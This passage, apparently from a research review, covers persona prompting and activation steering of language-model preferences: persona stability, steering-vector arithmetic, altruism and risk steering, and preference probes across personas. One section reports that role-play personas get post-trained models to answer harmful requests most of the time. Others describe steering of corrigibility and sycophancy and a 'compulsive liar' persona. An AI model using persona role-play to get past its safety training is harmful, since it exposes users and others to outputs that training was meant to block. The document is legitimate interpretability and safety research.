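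To test the idea, Oh and colleagues took Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which had already been through ordinary post-training, and trained several versions of it on the same school mathematics problems. They then tested each version with 16 personas on MATH500, a harder mathematics test. Their persona stability score is the accuracy with the worst persona divided by the accuracy with the best, so a score of 1 means that the persona makes no difference. They also measured how consistently the model kept to its assigned identity in a separate role-play test.

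| Further training | Persona stability on MATH500 | Accuracy with the worst persona | Role-play consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.619 | 28.6% | 3.19 |
| Imitating worked solutions | 0.805 | 30.3% | 2.53 |
| Verifiable rewards | 0.675 | 34.0% | 3.06 |
| Verifiable rewards with personas mixed in | 0.818 | 41.0% | 3.41 |

Training with verifiable rewards made accuracy somewhat more stable and role-play slightly worse, as the argument predicts. But training on worked solutions damaged role-play about five times as much, so rewards were not especially harmful to personas in this experiment. The training data contained only one kind of response, and that seems to matter more than the use of rewards.

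Mixing personas into the training prompts improved both scores. The model still earned rewards only for correct answers, but it had to find them while playing different characters. Developers can therefore train a model heavily without making it worse at playing roles, if the training includes roles. Predicting what happens to persona prompts therefore requires details of the training data as well as the mathematical argument about reward gaps.

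These scores measure accuracy and style, not preferences. A mathematician and a carpenter who do equally well on a test may still prefer different activities. The gain in stability was also limited. On easy programming problems, training with verifiable rewards lowered stability slightly, from 0.741 to 0.721.

Oh and colleagues also compared released models. They had Qwen3-32B, which had been trained with verifiable rewards, and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B Instruct solve the same problems while playing a kindergartener. A judge model found Llama's answers more like a kindergartener's in 50.2% of pairs and Qwen's in 33.0%. The two models differ in much more than this training, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled experiment.

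Reasoning may also affect some personas more than others. *FURINA* (2025), a role-playing benchmark, compares well-known characters with characters that exist only in the prompt. Models did better on the well-known ones, and the gap was larger for reasoning models, reaching 19 points for DeepSeek-R1 in English. *FURINA* attributes the larger gap to reasoning that draws on prior knowledge of a character and neglects details in the prompt. Most personas in preference experiments are more like invented characters than famous ones, so if this explanation is right, a reasoning model might neglect their stated tastes even if it can play Sherlock Holmes convincingly.

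### How firmly models hold the default persona

If training made the default persona more stable, it should be hard to move models away from it. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu and colleagues examined this using models' internal activations. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles and averaged the activations for each role. The roles differed most along a direction with characters such as bards and ghosts at one end and consultants and reviewers at the other. The default persona lay almost at the consultants' end.

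This direction existed in some form before post-training. The main directions along which roles differ were nearly the same in Gemma's base version as in its post-trained version. When the researchers steered base models towards the Assistant end of this direction, the models were more likely to describe themselves as therapists, consultants and other helpful people. Post-training seems to have placed the model in a region that already existed, and the researchers conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" the model there.

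Their behavioural results support this. When the prompt assigned a persona likely to comply with harmful requests, the models gave harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same kind of question without a persona. Even the lowest rate with a persona and the highest rate without one differ by about 3.7 in log-odds. These models had all been through extensive post-training, much of it meant to prevent such answers, but a few sentences of role-play still produced them most of the time.

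Later user requests can also bring back the default persona. In one conversation, Qwen played a broker of inside information and readily answered unethical questions. After several requests for ordinary explanations, its activations returned to the Assistant's usual range, and it refused a question about getting a fake passport in half of the repeated runs. More generally, the latest user message predicted the model's position on the axis well, and practical, well-defined tasks kept it near the Assistant's end. A long series of choices between practical tasks might therefore be enough to weaken a persona, although the study didn't test this.

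None of the three models was a frontier model, and all were tested without reasoning, so newer models may be held more firmly to the Assistant persona. Developers have a reason to strengthen that hold. When the researchers limited how far the activations could move from the Assistant's end, harmful answers to persona prompts fell by nearly 60%, with no loss on tests of ability. If developers train a similar limit into future models, persona prompts will have less effect by design.

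The Allen Institute for AI released a checkpoint of its OLMo-3 models after each stage of post-training, so researchers can study the stages separately. In *AntiPaSTO*, Clark (2026) tried to steer these 7-billion-parameter models towards honesty or dishonesty on moral dilemmas. Clark used a small trained add-on that adjusts the model's weights, rather than a persona prompt or an ordinary steering vector. The score rises when answers flip in the intended direction and falls when they flip the wrong way or when unrelated answers change.

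On the branch trained for chat and safety, the score fell from 1.8 after imitation training to 0.6 after preference training and 0.3 at the end. On the reasoning branch, it fell from 4.2 to 1.2 and then rose to 6.4. Clark takes this as a sign that safety training reduces steerability while reasoning training preserves it. If so, further post-training does not always have the same effect.

The evidence for this is weak. The OLMo checkpoints all have low scores, compared with 31.2 for the same method on Gemma-3-1B. The study's scores typically vary by 5 to 7 points between random seeds, about as much as the widest gap among the checkpoints, though low scores like these may vary less. The base model scored 0.0, so steerability did not simply decline from a high starting point.

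Clark's results for prompts on the final reasoning model are more relevant to personas. Telling the model to be honest moved its answers on honesty questions from 0.3 to −0.4 in log-odds, and telling it to be dishonest had the same effect.

### Size and release date

Studies of model size show no general decline in the effect of personas as models get larger. *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* (2026) covers Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Personas changed accuracy on reasoning tests most at 7 billion parameters and hardly at all at 14 billion, but their effect on instruction following stayed large at every size. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) includes four Qwen3.5 models, from 4 to 397 billion parameters, and reports that personas made every model tested worse at following instructions precisely.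 A larger model may solve an equation equally well in any role and still be affected by the role in other ways. Neither study measured preferences.

The closest thing to a comparison between model generations is *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave twelve models personas and had them take part in versions of 15 earlier studies with people, including one that tested whether people reveal more about themselves on a casual quiz than on a formal survey. They then scored how closely the simulated results matched the human ones, from 0 to 100. With only demographic labels as personas, the GPT-5 models averaged 59.9 and the GPT-4.1 models 57.0. More reasoning made little difference to GPT-5, which scored 60.0 with minimal reasoning and 59.1 with a medium amount.

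Li and colleagues also replaced the demographic labels with detailed personas written for each scenario. This helped some models and hurt others, regardless of their generation. GPT-4.1 gained 7.4 points, while GPT-4.1 Mini, from the same generation, lost 6.6.

On questionnaires about attitudes, the detailed personas lowered GPT-5's score from 67.6 to 40.4. This made GPT-5 worse at simulating people, but its answers also changed a great deal, which would not happen if newer models ignored personas. The scores measure how well the answers match people's, not how much the personas changed them. A model could respond strongly to a persona and keep the same score, so the study cannot show whether GPT-5 responds more or less than GPT-4.1.

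Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context of the five models that Trhlik and colleagues tested in different writing jobs, so results on context don't suggest that recent models have become rigid either.

### When the default already fits the persona

A persona can also have little effect because the model would have made the same choice anyway. In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They stopped forty stories partway through and had a language model play the main characters from there. At each of 3,846 consequential choices, they also checked what the model would do without the persona, keeping only the character's name, location and memories. A judge model classified each action by how hard the character pushed, from giving way to using force or deception.

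In about three quarters of the choices, the default action was already one the persona allowed. Across six models from different companies, the persona changed the action to a fitting one in fewer than one in five cases. Much of the models' apparent obedience to the persona was therefore their default behavior.

The models also held characters back in about one choice in six, staying cautious where the persona called for pressing harder. They did not do this because they had forgotten the role. Interviews during the story showed that the characters' traits and relationships remained intact, and a character's interview score did not predict how far the persona changed its choices.

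If newer models' default preferences already match those of more personas, the same prompts will appear to have less effect on them, even if they can play a role just as well. A fair comparison across generations would need options on which the persona and each model's default clearly disagree. It would also need to measure shifts in log-odds, so that a stronger default isn't mistaken for a weaker persona effect, and to ask each model which option the persona would prefer. If a newer model identified that option correctly but still chose its own default, that would be evidence of resistance to the persona.

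## Building a steering vector and applying it to choices

A persona prompt changes a model's choices only if the model adopts the role, which heavy training can prevent. A steering vector changes the model's activations directly, so the prompt can stay the same. The hard part is finding a vector that corresponds to the preference. The standard method is to compare the model's activations on two contrasting sets of texts.

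### From two sets of texts to a vector

Suppose a researcher wants to make a model more generous. The researcher collects texts that show generosity and texts that show selfishness, matched as closely as possible in other respects. The model reads each text while the researcher records the residual stream at one layer. This gives one list of activations per token, so the researcher either averages over the tokens or takes the list at one chosen token. Averaging the results for the generous texts gives μ₊, and averaging those for the selfish texts gives μ₋. The steering vector is the difference of means:

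*v* = μ₊ − μ₋

Any two texts differ in many irrelevant ways, such as length and topic. Over hundreds of texts these differences tend to cancel, while the difference in generosity remains.

When the model answers a new question, the researcher adds this vector to its activations *h* at that layer, multiplied by the steering strength *a*:

*h′* = *h* + *a* · *v*

A positive *a* should make the model more generous and a negative *a* less so.

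Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) built a steering vector from a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) averaged over hundreds of pairs in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, which later papers often cite as Rimsky et al. Chen, Arditi and colleagues automated the writing of the contrasting prompts in *Persona Vectors* (2025), so a researcher only has to describe the trait.

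### A worked example

Real activations have thousands of numbers per token, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose three generous texts produce the activations (3, 1), (5, 2) and (4, 3), and three selfish texts produce (1, 2), (2, 0) and (0, 1). The means are (4, 2) and (1, 1), so *v* is (3, 1).

A new question, whether to share a prize, produces *h* = (2, 2). Suppose the later layers compute the log-odds of sharing as the first number minus the second, minus 1.

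| Strength *a* | Steered activations | Log-odds of sharing | Probability of sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | (−1, 1) | −3 | 5% |
| 0 | (2, 2) | −1 | 27% |
| 0.5 | (3.5, 2.5) | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | (5, 3) | 1 | 73% |
| 2 | (8, 4) | 3 | 95% |

Each unit of strength adds 2 to the log-odds, because the first number in *v* exceeds the second by 2.

The vector is built from the difference between the two sets of texts, without regard to how the later layers use that difference. If those layers computed the log-odds as twice the second number minus the first, each unit of strength would lower the log-odds by 1, and the generosity vector would make the model less generous. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) reports 15 combinations of model and concept in which the vector separated the two kinds of text very well, but adding it had the opposite of the intended effect.

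A researcher can catch this by steering slightly in both directions on neutral prompts and checking which direction produces more of the trait, as *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) recommends. One set of prompts may not be enough, however. In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a fixed vector meant to favour correct answers favoured whichever answer the model already leaned towards, even when that answer was wrong.

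### Where the contrast comes from

The texts on the negative side can show the opposite of the trait or just lack it. *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026) distinguishes these two comparisons. Subtracting selfish texts from generous ones gives a direction from selfishness to generosity, while subtracting neutral texts gives a direction from ordinary behaviour to generosity. If the researcher averages the generous and selfish texts and subtracts neutral ones, the vector should point towards the topic of sharing rather than towards generosity or selfishness. *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026) uses this last method for emotional tone.

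Pairs of prompts are the easiest source of contrast. Panickssery and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, such as whether the model consents to developers changing it to use more slang. The two prompts in each pair asked the same question but ended with different answer letters, and they recorded the activations at that letter. Since only one token differed, subtracting one prompt's activations from the other's removed most irrelevant variation.

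A researcher can also start from the model's measured choices, fit a linear formula that predicts utility scores from activations, and use the formula's weights as the vector. Gilg and colleagues built their preference vector this way, so it depends on what the model picks rather than on anyone's idea of how a preference is expressed in writing.

A third source is a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to express a model's activations as a sum of a few "features" from a very large collection. Many features correspond to something recognisable, such as a topic or an emotion, and each feature has a direction that can serve as a steering vector. The researcher has to find the right feature, and the collection may not contain one.

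Finally, the researcher can train the vector directly, adjusting its numbers until the steered model produces a set of example responses. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) compared these methods in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, on a benchmark where the model has to include a given concept in fluent, relevant answers. On Gemma-2-9B, difference-of-means vectors scored 0.32 out of 2, learned features 0.55, the best trained vectors about 0.9 and a plain prompt 1.08. *On representation steering* therefore advises researchers to always start with a prompting baseline. However, the benchmark rewards mentioning a concept, and the best method for that may not be the best for changing a choice.

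A steering vector can shift preferences even if the contrast used to build it doesn't involve them. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) identified emotion directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026), these directions predict and causally influence the model's preferences.

*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested 50 behaviours and found no meaningful relationship between how far apart the two sets of activations lie and how well the vector steers. This suggests that the distance is not a useful way to judge a vector before using it.

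### Choosing the layer

Most researchers try every layer. Panickssery and colleagues added and subtracted each vector at each layer in turn and measured the effect on 50 held-out questions per behaviour. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, which has 32 layers, steering worked best at and around layer 13. In the 13-billion version, the best layer was usually 14 or 15.

Steering at too early a layer can produce misleading results. *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (2026) studied the choice between two grammatical forms, as in "gave the child a book" and "gave a book to the child", using one vector for each form. The two vectors should push the choice in opposite directions. In Llama 2 13B, they did so from layer 15 onwards, but vectors from layer 10 often pushed it the same way.

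The layer where a probe best predicts a model's preferences may not be the best layer for steering them. In Gemma-3-27B, the probe worked best at layer 32, but steering with the preference vector worked best at layer 23. A sweep to find the steering layer therefore has to measure how steering at each layer changes the model's choices.

### Choosing the token positions

Adding a generosity vector at every token may make the model more generous in general. Making it prefer one particular option requires steering the options differently, so Gilg and colleagues added their vector on the tokens of one task and subtracted it on the tokens of the other.

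Steering more tokens also impairs a model more. Bao and colleagues steered models towards unrelated concepts while the models solved school arithmetic problems. Vectors applied to the prompt and every generated token reduced accuracy by 68 to 90 percentage points, while vectors applied to only four prompt tokens reduced it by 18 to 29 points. The researchers trained the two kinds of vector separately, and they warn that a vector trained for every token can't simply be applied to four instead.

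Panickssery and colleagues steer only the tokens after the prompt. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) describes a compromise in which the researcher steers only the first few positions, or gradually reduces the steering strength to zero over the response.

### Choosing the strength

A strength is meaningless without the length of the vector, because doubling every number in *v* and halving *a* leaves the intervention unchanged. Turner and colleagues typically used strengths below 15, while a study of risk preferences went up to 900 because its authors had first scaled their vectors to length 1. The size of the activations also varies between layers and models, so an addition that swamps one layer may be negligible at another. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) deals with both problems by expressing the strength as a fraction of the activations' own length:

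*h′* = *h* + *a* · ‖*h*‖ · *v̂*

Here ‖*h*‖ is the length of *h*, and *v̂* is *v* scaled to length 1. In the worked example, *h* has length 2.83, so a relative strength of 0.5 adds a vector of length 1.41, which is about (1.34, 0.45).

In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) used a simplified model to work out the effects of increasing the strength, then checked the results on eleven language models. The probability that the output shows the intended concept mostly follows an S-shaped curve as the strength grows. The language model's error in predicting ordinary text also rises, at first with the square of the strength, so doubling a small strength roughly quadruples the added error. This is because training has already brought the error close to a minimum, where the curve is flat and a step in either direction raises the error slowly at first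 and then faster.

At extreme strengths, the prompt has almost no effect on the response. Each layer rescales its input before using it, so what it computes depends mainly on the direction of the activations. With a strength of 100, the activations in the worked example become (302, 102). A very different prompt with activations (−5, 4) ends up at (295, 104), which points in almost the same direction, so the model would respond almost identically to both.

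Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest choosing the strength in two steps. The researcher first finds the highest strength at which the output still depends on the prompt and hasn't collapsed onto a few tokens, then picks the strength within that range that produces most of the concept while keeping the loss of quality below a set limit. The best strength varies by prompt, so any fixed value is a compromise.

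### Risk preferences in Gemma-2-9B

In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) built three vectors for Gemma-2-9B to test how much the source of the contrast matters. One was the average difference between words such as "danger" and "gamble" and words such as "safety" and "prudence". The other two came from the model's behaviour towards gambles that paid $0, $50 or $100 with varying probabilities.

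For one of these, the researchers asked the model for the most it would pay to take part in each gamble, which economists call the certainty equivalent. For the other, they had the model make a chain of 3,000 choices between two gambles, replacing the rejected gamble with a random new one after each choice.

Gambles the model likes survive longer in such a chain. If the choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, the chain spends time on each gamble in proportion to π = exp(*u*), where *u* is the gamble's utility score. To see why, suppose the time shares already have these proportions. Moves from gamble 1 to gamble 2 then happen at a rate proportional to

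π₁ · π₂ / (π₁ + π₂)

Swapping the two gambles doesn't change the formula, so moves in the two directions balance and the time shares stay constant. The researchers can therefore use these shares as scores without comparing every pair.

Zhu and colleagues then recorded the model's activations as it judged how appealing each gamble was. They fitted a linear formula to predict the behavioural scores from these activations and used its weights as the vector. They tested all three vectors on four choices taken from research on human decisions.

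| | Risky option | Sure option |
|---|---|---|
| Likely gain | 80% chance of winning $4,000 | Win $3,000 |
| Unlikely gain | 5% chance of winning $100 | Win $5 |
| Likely loss | 80% chance of losing $4,000 | Lose $3,000 |
| Unlikely loss | 5% chance of losing $100 | Lose $5 |

The word vector had little effect. Both vectors derived from behaviour made the model choose the risky option more often when the researchers added them and less often when they subtracted them.

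This is good evidence that a model's own choices can yield a vector that works in both directions. It is weaker evidence against building vectors from contrasting texts, because isolated words are a crude source. The lists also set "loss" against "gain", so the vector may have mixed up risk with bad outcomes. The researchers picked the best layer for each vector (41, 39 and 39) using the same four gambles they report results on, which probably exaggerates the effects of all three. The behavioural scores measure how much the model likes a gamble, so the vectors might make gambling more attractive without making the model more tolerant of risk elsewhere.

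Zhu and colleagues also had the model rate how risky 150 real activities were, such as bungee jumping or cheating on an exam. The vector from the chain of choices had the largest effect in both directions. But when they subtracted the vectors, the word vector had a larger effect than the one from certainty equivalents. The best layers changed to 2, 28 and 8, so a layer that suits choices may not suit ratings, even for the same vector.

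### Altruism in two models

Two studies from 2026 tried to make models more or less altruistic in economic games. In the Dictator Game, the model receives $100 and decides how much to give to another player, who has no say. In the Ultimatum Game, the other player can reject the offer, which leaves both with nothing.

In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B respond to 50 moral dilemmas with instructions that encouraged either altruism or self-interest, giving 500 combinations of instruction and dilemma. A judge model rated the responses, and the researchers kept only pairs in which the altruistic response scored at least 50 out of 100 and the self-interested one scored less. They averaged the activations over each response and steered at layer 20 of 28.

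Steering at a strength of 3 raised the average gift in the Dictator Game from $15 to $55. Subtracting the vector worked much less well. The model became slightly more selfish down to a strength of −2, but at more negative strengths its offers in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games went up.

Steering changed the model's wording more consistently than the amounts it gave. In the Dictator Game, the word "utility" appeared 1.5 times per response at a strength of −3, 0.2 times without steering and 0.02 times at a strength of 3. In a game where the model had earlier cost the other player $100, raising the strength from 0 to 5 tripled its altruism ratings but increased its payment by only half. A separate vector for forgiveness made the model sound more forgiving but send less money to a partner who had let it down. The model described the smaller sum as a cautious way of rebuilding trust.

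In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a single intervention to make choices either more generous or more selfish. They gave Llama-3.1-8B otherwise identical prompts that described it as either a "generous" or a "selfish" decision maker, then used a sparse autoencoder to split the resulting difference in activations into features. They kept the features that responded consistently across nine versions of the prompt pair, then narrowed these to 655 that were relatively more active on either quick-association tasks or multi-step reasoning tasks. They combined these features into a vector for each layer and added the vectors at the intermediate layers under a prompt with no persona.

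In the Dictator Game, positive strengths moved the gift towards an equal split and negative ones towards zero. The same vectors also worked in games that were not used to build them. In the Trust Game, the money the model sends triples, and the other player may return some of it. The model sent 16.4% of its money without steering, 43.2% at a strength of 1 and 2.8% at −1. Steering vectors do not always transfer this well. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) found that vectors for writing style lost much of their effect on new tasks.

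To check that the vectors didn't simply raise or lower any number the model produced, Zhang and colleagues applied them to three reasoning puzzles with whole-number answers. In one, a bat and a ball together cost $12, the bat costs $10 more than the ball, and the model has to find the price of the ball. The answers hardly changed. This is a useful placebo test, but a numerical question the model is unsure about would make it stricter, because a shift in log-odds barely changes the probability of an answer that is already nearly certain.

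The vectors also probably do not represent altruism itself. Positive steering raised the smallest offer the model would accept in the Ultimatum Game, whereas a purely generous player would accept less. A preference for equal splits explains this better. *IDEEA* (2026) separates four motives in the Dictator Game: beating the other player, equalising payoffs, maximising one's own payoff and maximising the total.

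Zhang and colleagues' games with multipliers could help distinguish these motives. If every dollar sent becomes four, a player with $100 who wants equal payoffs sends $20, and one who wants the largest total sends all of it. If every dollar sent shrinks to 25 cents, the first player sends $80 and the second sends nothing. Positive steering increased transfers in both games, but we would need the amounts to tell which motive it strengthened.

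### Why the two studies differ

Qwen gave away only $15 by default, so its gifts had little room to fall, while Llama gave 46.4%. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) likewise finds that steering adds little to traits a model already shows by default. But Llama's transfers in the Trust Game started at 16.4% and still fell to 2.8%, so a low starting point does not prevent negative steering from working, and it cannot explain why Qwen's offers rose.

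Incoherent responses might raise the average offer even when steering makes most responses more selfish. For example, if four in five responses offer $10 and the fifth is confused and offers $50, the average is $18, above the unsteered $15. At high strengths in either direction, Qwen's stated reasons sometimes contradicted its final choice, and it occasionally switched between English and Chinese. Coherence can also break down sooner in one direction than in the other. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that steering towards joy kept the text fluent, while steering the opposite way, towards anger, produced garbled profanity.

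Zhang and colleagues' measurements would not have shown such a breakdown in the same way. They computed an average from the valid amounts among the ten most likely next tokens, whereas Sun and Zhang sampled full responses with reasons. Zhang and colleagues also report results for strengths of 1 and −1, and Qwen too moved in the intended direction at mild negative strengths. The two studies' strength scales aren't comparable, so Llama's offers might also rise under stronger steering.

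The contrasts also differed. Qwen behaved much the same with selfish instructions as with none, so its vector mostly ran from ordinary behaviour to altruism. Llama gave 46.4% with no persona, 49.1% as a generous decision maker and 22.1% as a selfish one, so its contrast included a clear shift towards selfishness. Building both kinds of vector for both models and testing them on the same games at the same relative strengths would show which of these differences matters.

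### One line or two

Adding a vector and subtracting it change the activations by equal and opposite amounts. The log-odds would also shift by equal and opposite amounts if generosity and selfishness were opposite ends of a single line and the later layers responded evenly along it. Sun and Zhang suggest that altruism and selfishness may instead lie along different directions.

In a second invented example, the first number represents concern for others and the second represents concern for one's own payoff. Ordinary texts average (1, 1), altruistic ones (4, 1) and selfish ones (1, 4). The vector from ordinary to altruistic texts is (3, 0). Subtracting it from an ordinary state gives (−2, 1), which leaves self-interest unchanged and lowers concern for others to a level that none of the texts produced. The model may not behave sensibly in that state. To make it selfish, the researcher needs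 to add the vector from ordinary to selfish texts, which is (0, 3).

Comparing these two vectors tests whether both traits lie on one line. If they do, the vectors should point in opposite directions, but in the example they are at right angles. Subtracting selfish texts from altruistic ones would have hidden this, because it merges the two differences into the single vector (3, −3).

Uneven effects alone are not conclusive, because the later layers are not linear and an amount of money can't fall below zero. The imbalance also varies between behaviours. Panickssery and colleagues steered Llama 2 13B with strengths of 1 and −1. Adding the vector for accepting human correction raised the average probability of such answers from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. In log-odds, those shifts are about 1.3 up and 0.5 down. For refusals, the downward shift was larger,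 about 1.0 compared with 0.5 upward. For sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, adding and subtracting the vector both lowered the probability of sycophantic answers.

Steering can also shift task preferences more in one direction than the other. When Gilg and colleagues steered only one of two harmless tasks, subtracting the preference vector could fully control the choice, while adding it gave only a small boost. A utility score puts liked and disliked tasks on a single scale because that summarises the model's choices well, but the model may compute attraction and aversion separately. A researcher who wants to weaken a preference may therefore do better to build a vector for the opposite preference than to subtract the vector that strengthens it.

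## One preference direction tested across several personas

Gilg and colleagues built their preference vector from choices Gemma-3-27B made as its default persona, the Assistant. The vector should be of little use for predicting or steering the choices of a sadist persona if it captures only what the Assistant likes, but it should work on both if different personas share part of the process that ranks options. To test this, the researchers combined persona prompts and steering on the same pairs of tasks.

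### From choices to a probe

The 6,000 tasks came from five public collections, which included real requests to ChatGPT, competition mathematics and harmful requests. The model chose one task from each pair and carried it out. The researchers then used Thurstone's model to fit a utility score *u* to each task.

They then gave the model each task on its own, without mentioning a choice, and recorded the residual stream at the token that closes the user's message. The probe predicts a task's score from these activations with a linear formula:

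û = *w* · *x* + *b*

Here *x* is the list of activations, *w* gives each one a weight, and *b* is a constant. With 5,376 weights and only 4,000 tasks to fit them on, ordinary regression could match every score exactly by exploiting accidents in the data. Ridge regression avoids this by minimising

Σ(*u* − û)² + λ · ‖*w*‖²

The second term penalises large weights, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The fitted *w* is the preference vector.

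On tasks left out of the fitting, the probe's predictions correlated with the measured scores at 0.867 in Gemma-3-27B and 0.943 in Qwen-3.5-122B. The measured scores are stable across repeated runs. In an earlier report on the same project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, scores from new runs on Gemma correlated at 0.94 with the originals.

### What the text-encoder baseline rules out

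A probe could predict preferences fairly well just by recognising the topic, since Gemma likes mathematics and fiction and avoids harmful requests. To test for this, Gilg and colleagues trained the probe on 13 of 14 topics and tested it on the remaining one. The correlation fell only to 0.834 in Gemma and 0.872 in Qwen.

They also trained a probe to predict the same scores from the output of a text encoder, a model that summarises a text's content as a list of numbers. The encoder plays no part in Gemma's choices, so its probe shows how well content alone predicts them. This probe was less accurate than the probes on the models' own activations, and the gap widened on topics left out of training. The preference vector therefore probably doesn't just encode an obvious description of the task.

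The encoder's strength matters, however. The earlier report first used a very small encoder, which reached a correlation of only 0.35 on left-out topics. After a commenter called this baseline unfair, the author tried a much larger encoder, which came close to the 0.63 reached by a probe on Gemma's base version. Gemma may also represent descriptive details that even a good encoder misses. More convincing tests therefore keep the task the same and change the model's preferences.

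### A readout that follows the prompt

A request about cheese should appeal more to a model whose prompt says "You adore cheese", even though the request itself is the same. Gilg and colleagues used such prompts and their opposites, and compared the change in each task's probe score with the change in how often the model chose that task. Across tasks that matched the subject of the prompt, the two changes correlated at about 0.95.

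The probe might only be reacting to praise of a word that also appears in the task. To test this, the researchers used prompts that expressed love for cheese and dislike for mathematics, or the reverse, with tasks such as a mathematics problem about cheese. The correlation was still 0.88. In another test, they changed one sentence of a ten-sentence biography from expressing interest in a subject to expressing distaste for it. The probe ranked the matching task first out of 50 in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen.

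The most striking change came with the "evil" persona, a sadist named Damien Kross. The researchers took 500 harmful requests and had a language model rewrite each one as a benign request on the same topic. They then filled in the model's turn with a response that fulfilled each request, and read the probe score at the end of that response. By default, benign tasks scored 4.52 higher than harmful ones on average. With the Kross prompt, harmful tasks scored 1.15 higher.

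The encoder's probe still favoured benign tasks, but the gap shrank from 3.23 to 1.01, so about two fifths of the change in Gemma's readout also appeared in the encoder's summary of the text. The rest is evidence that Gemma's activations carry information about the persona's tastes that the encoder does not capture. A persona prompt alone isn't enough to reverse the gap, since Aura, a persona that believes it has subjective experience, only narrowed it.

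The reversal occurred only in Gemma and only at the end of the prewritten response. At the end of the user's message, the gap narrowed but didn't change sign, and in Qwen it narrowed at both positions. The preference vector gives true statements higher scores than false ones, and telling Gemma that it is a compulsive liar reverses this. An instruction to lie also reversed the encoder's readout, so a reversal is not unique to the activations of the model that makes the choices.

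### Six personas with different tastes

To avoid testing near copies of the Assistant, Gilg and colleagues first measured the preferences of 15 personas on 500 tasks. They grouped personas with similar preferences and took one from each group. Besides Kross, Aura and the mathematician, they chose a strategist who wants power, a contrarian who rejects the obvious choice and a slacker who avoids effort. The scores of the most similar pair, the strategist and the mathematician, correlated at only 0.51 on the full set of tasks.

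The researchers then applied the Assistant's probe to activations recorded under each persona prompt. If the probe detected only what the Assistant would like, its predictions should match Kross's preferences no better than the Assistant's scores do. The Assistant's scores had a correlation of −0.15 with Kross's, while the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.24 with Kross's. The researchers also trained a probe on each persona and tested it on every other one. In all 42 combinations, the probe did better than expected from the similarity between the two personas' scores.

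These results support only modest sharing across personas. A correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in Kross's preferences. In the earlier report, which used a somewhat different set-up, the default probe's predictions correlated with the sadist's preferences at −0.16, compared with 0.68 for a probe trained on a milder villain.

A probe's predictions for a new persona also reflect the preferences of the persona it was trained on. Across 30 combinations of training and test personas that did not involve the Assistant, the predictions correlated at 0.67 with the training persona's scores but only at 0.43 with the test persona's. With the total fixed at 2,000 tasks, training on four personas instead of one raised the average correlation on a new persona from 0.49 to 0.71.

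The same comparisons bear on the idea that a single agent with its own goals lies behind every persona. If that agent had the Assistant's preferences, the probes' errors should lean towards those preferences whichever persona they came from. But the errors resembled the mathematician's preferences slightly more than the Assistant's, and Aura's and the strategist's about as much as the Assistant's. This is evidence against an Assistant hidden behind the other personas, though a hidden agent could have different preferences from the Assistant.

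### Pushing one task up and the other down

Gilg and colleagues pushed one task up and the other down, taking each task in turn and in both orders, so the steered task's share without any push is 50% by design. The shares of about 1% and 99% come from the strongest push shown, 0.06 times the average size of the activations. The researchers raised the limit from 0.05 to 0.06 after seeing the results, so both figures are exploratory. Steering had a similar effect when one task was harmful and the other benign.

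The same vector, derived only from the Assistant's choices, moved the share from about 5% to 95% on average under the six persona prompts. The shift for individual personas ranged from 81 to 96 percentage points. In log-odds, a shift from 5% to 95% is about 5.9, compared with 9.2 for a shift from 1% to 99%. The persona prompts therefore seem to weaken the effect more than is apparent from the percentages, although log-odds this close to 0% and 100% depend on few answers.

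Random vectors of the same length had no effect. The preference vector's effect was concentrated in layers 17 to 26, peaked at layer 23 and collapsed above layer 35. The earlier report used a vector from layer 31, where a probe predicts preferences well but steering is past its peak. This may explain why it found a shift of only about 17 percentage points, even though it used pairs on which the model was undecided.

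Steering only one of the two tasks had about half the effect, and steering upward did little when both tasks were benign. Gilg and colleagues attribute the weak upward effect to saturation, since benign tasks may already be near the top of the range the model can represent.

Two further results support this explanation. When at least one task was harmful, and so started lower, pushes up and down had nearly equal effects. Under the Kross prompt, which makes constructive tasks unattractive, adding the vector to one of two benign tasks raised its share of choices above 70%, compared with about 50% under the default persona. If attraction and aversion used separate directions and this vector covered only aversion, upward pushes should have stayed weak in these cases too.

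### Where the choice is stored

The probe works best several layers later than steering does. An experiment by Gilg and colleagues suggests why. They gave Gemma the same two tasks in opposite orders, then copied the activations at the token that closes the user's message from one run into the other. If the copied activations encoded the choice, the model should switch to the other task.

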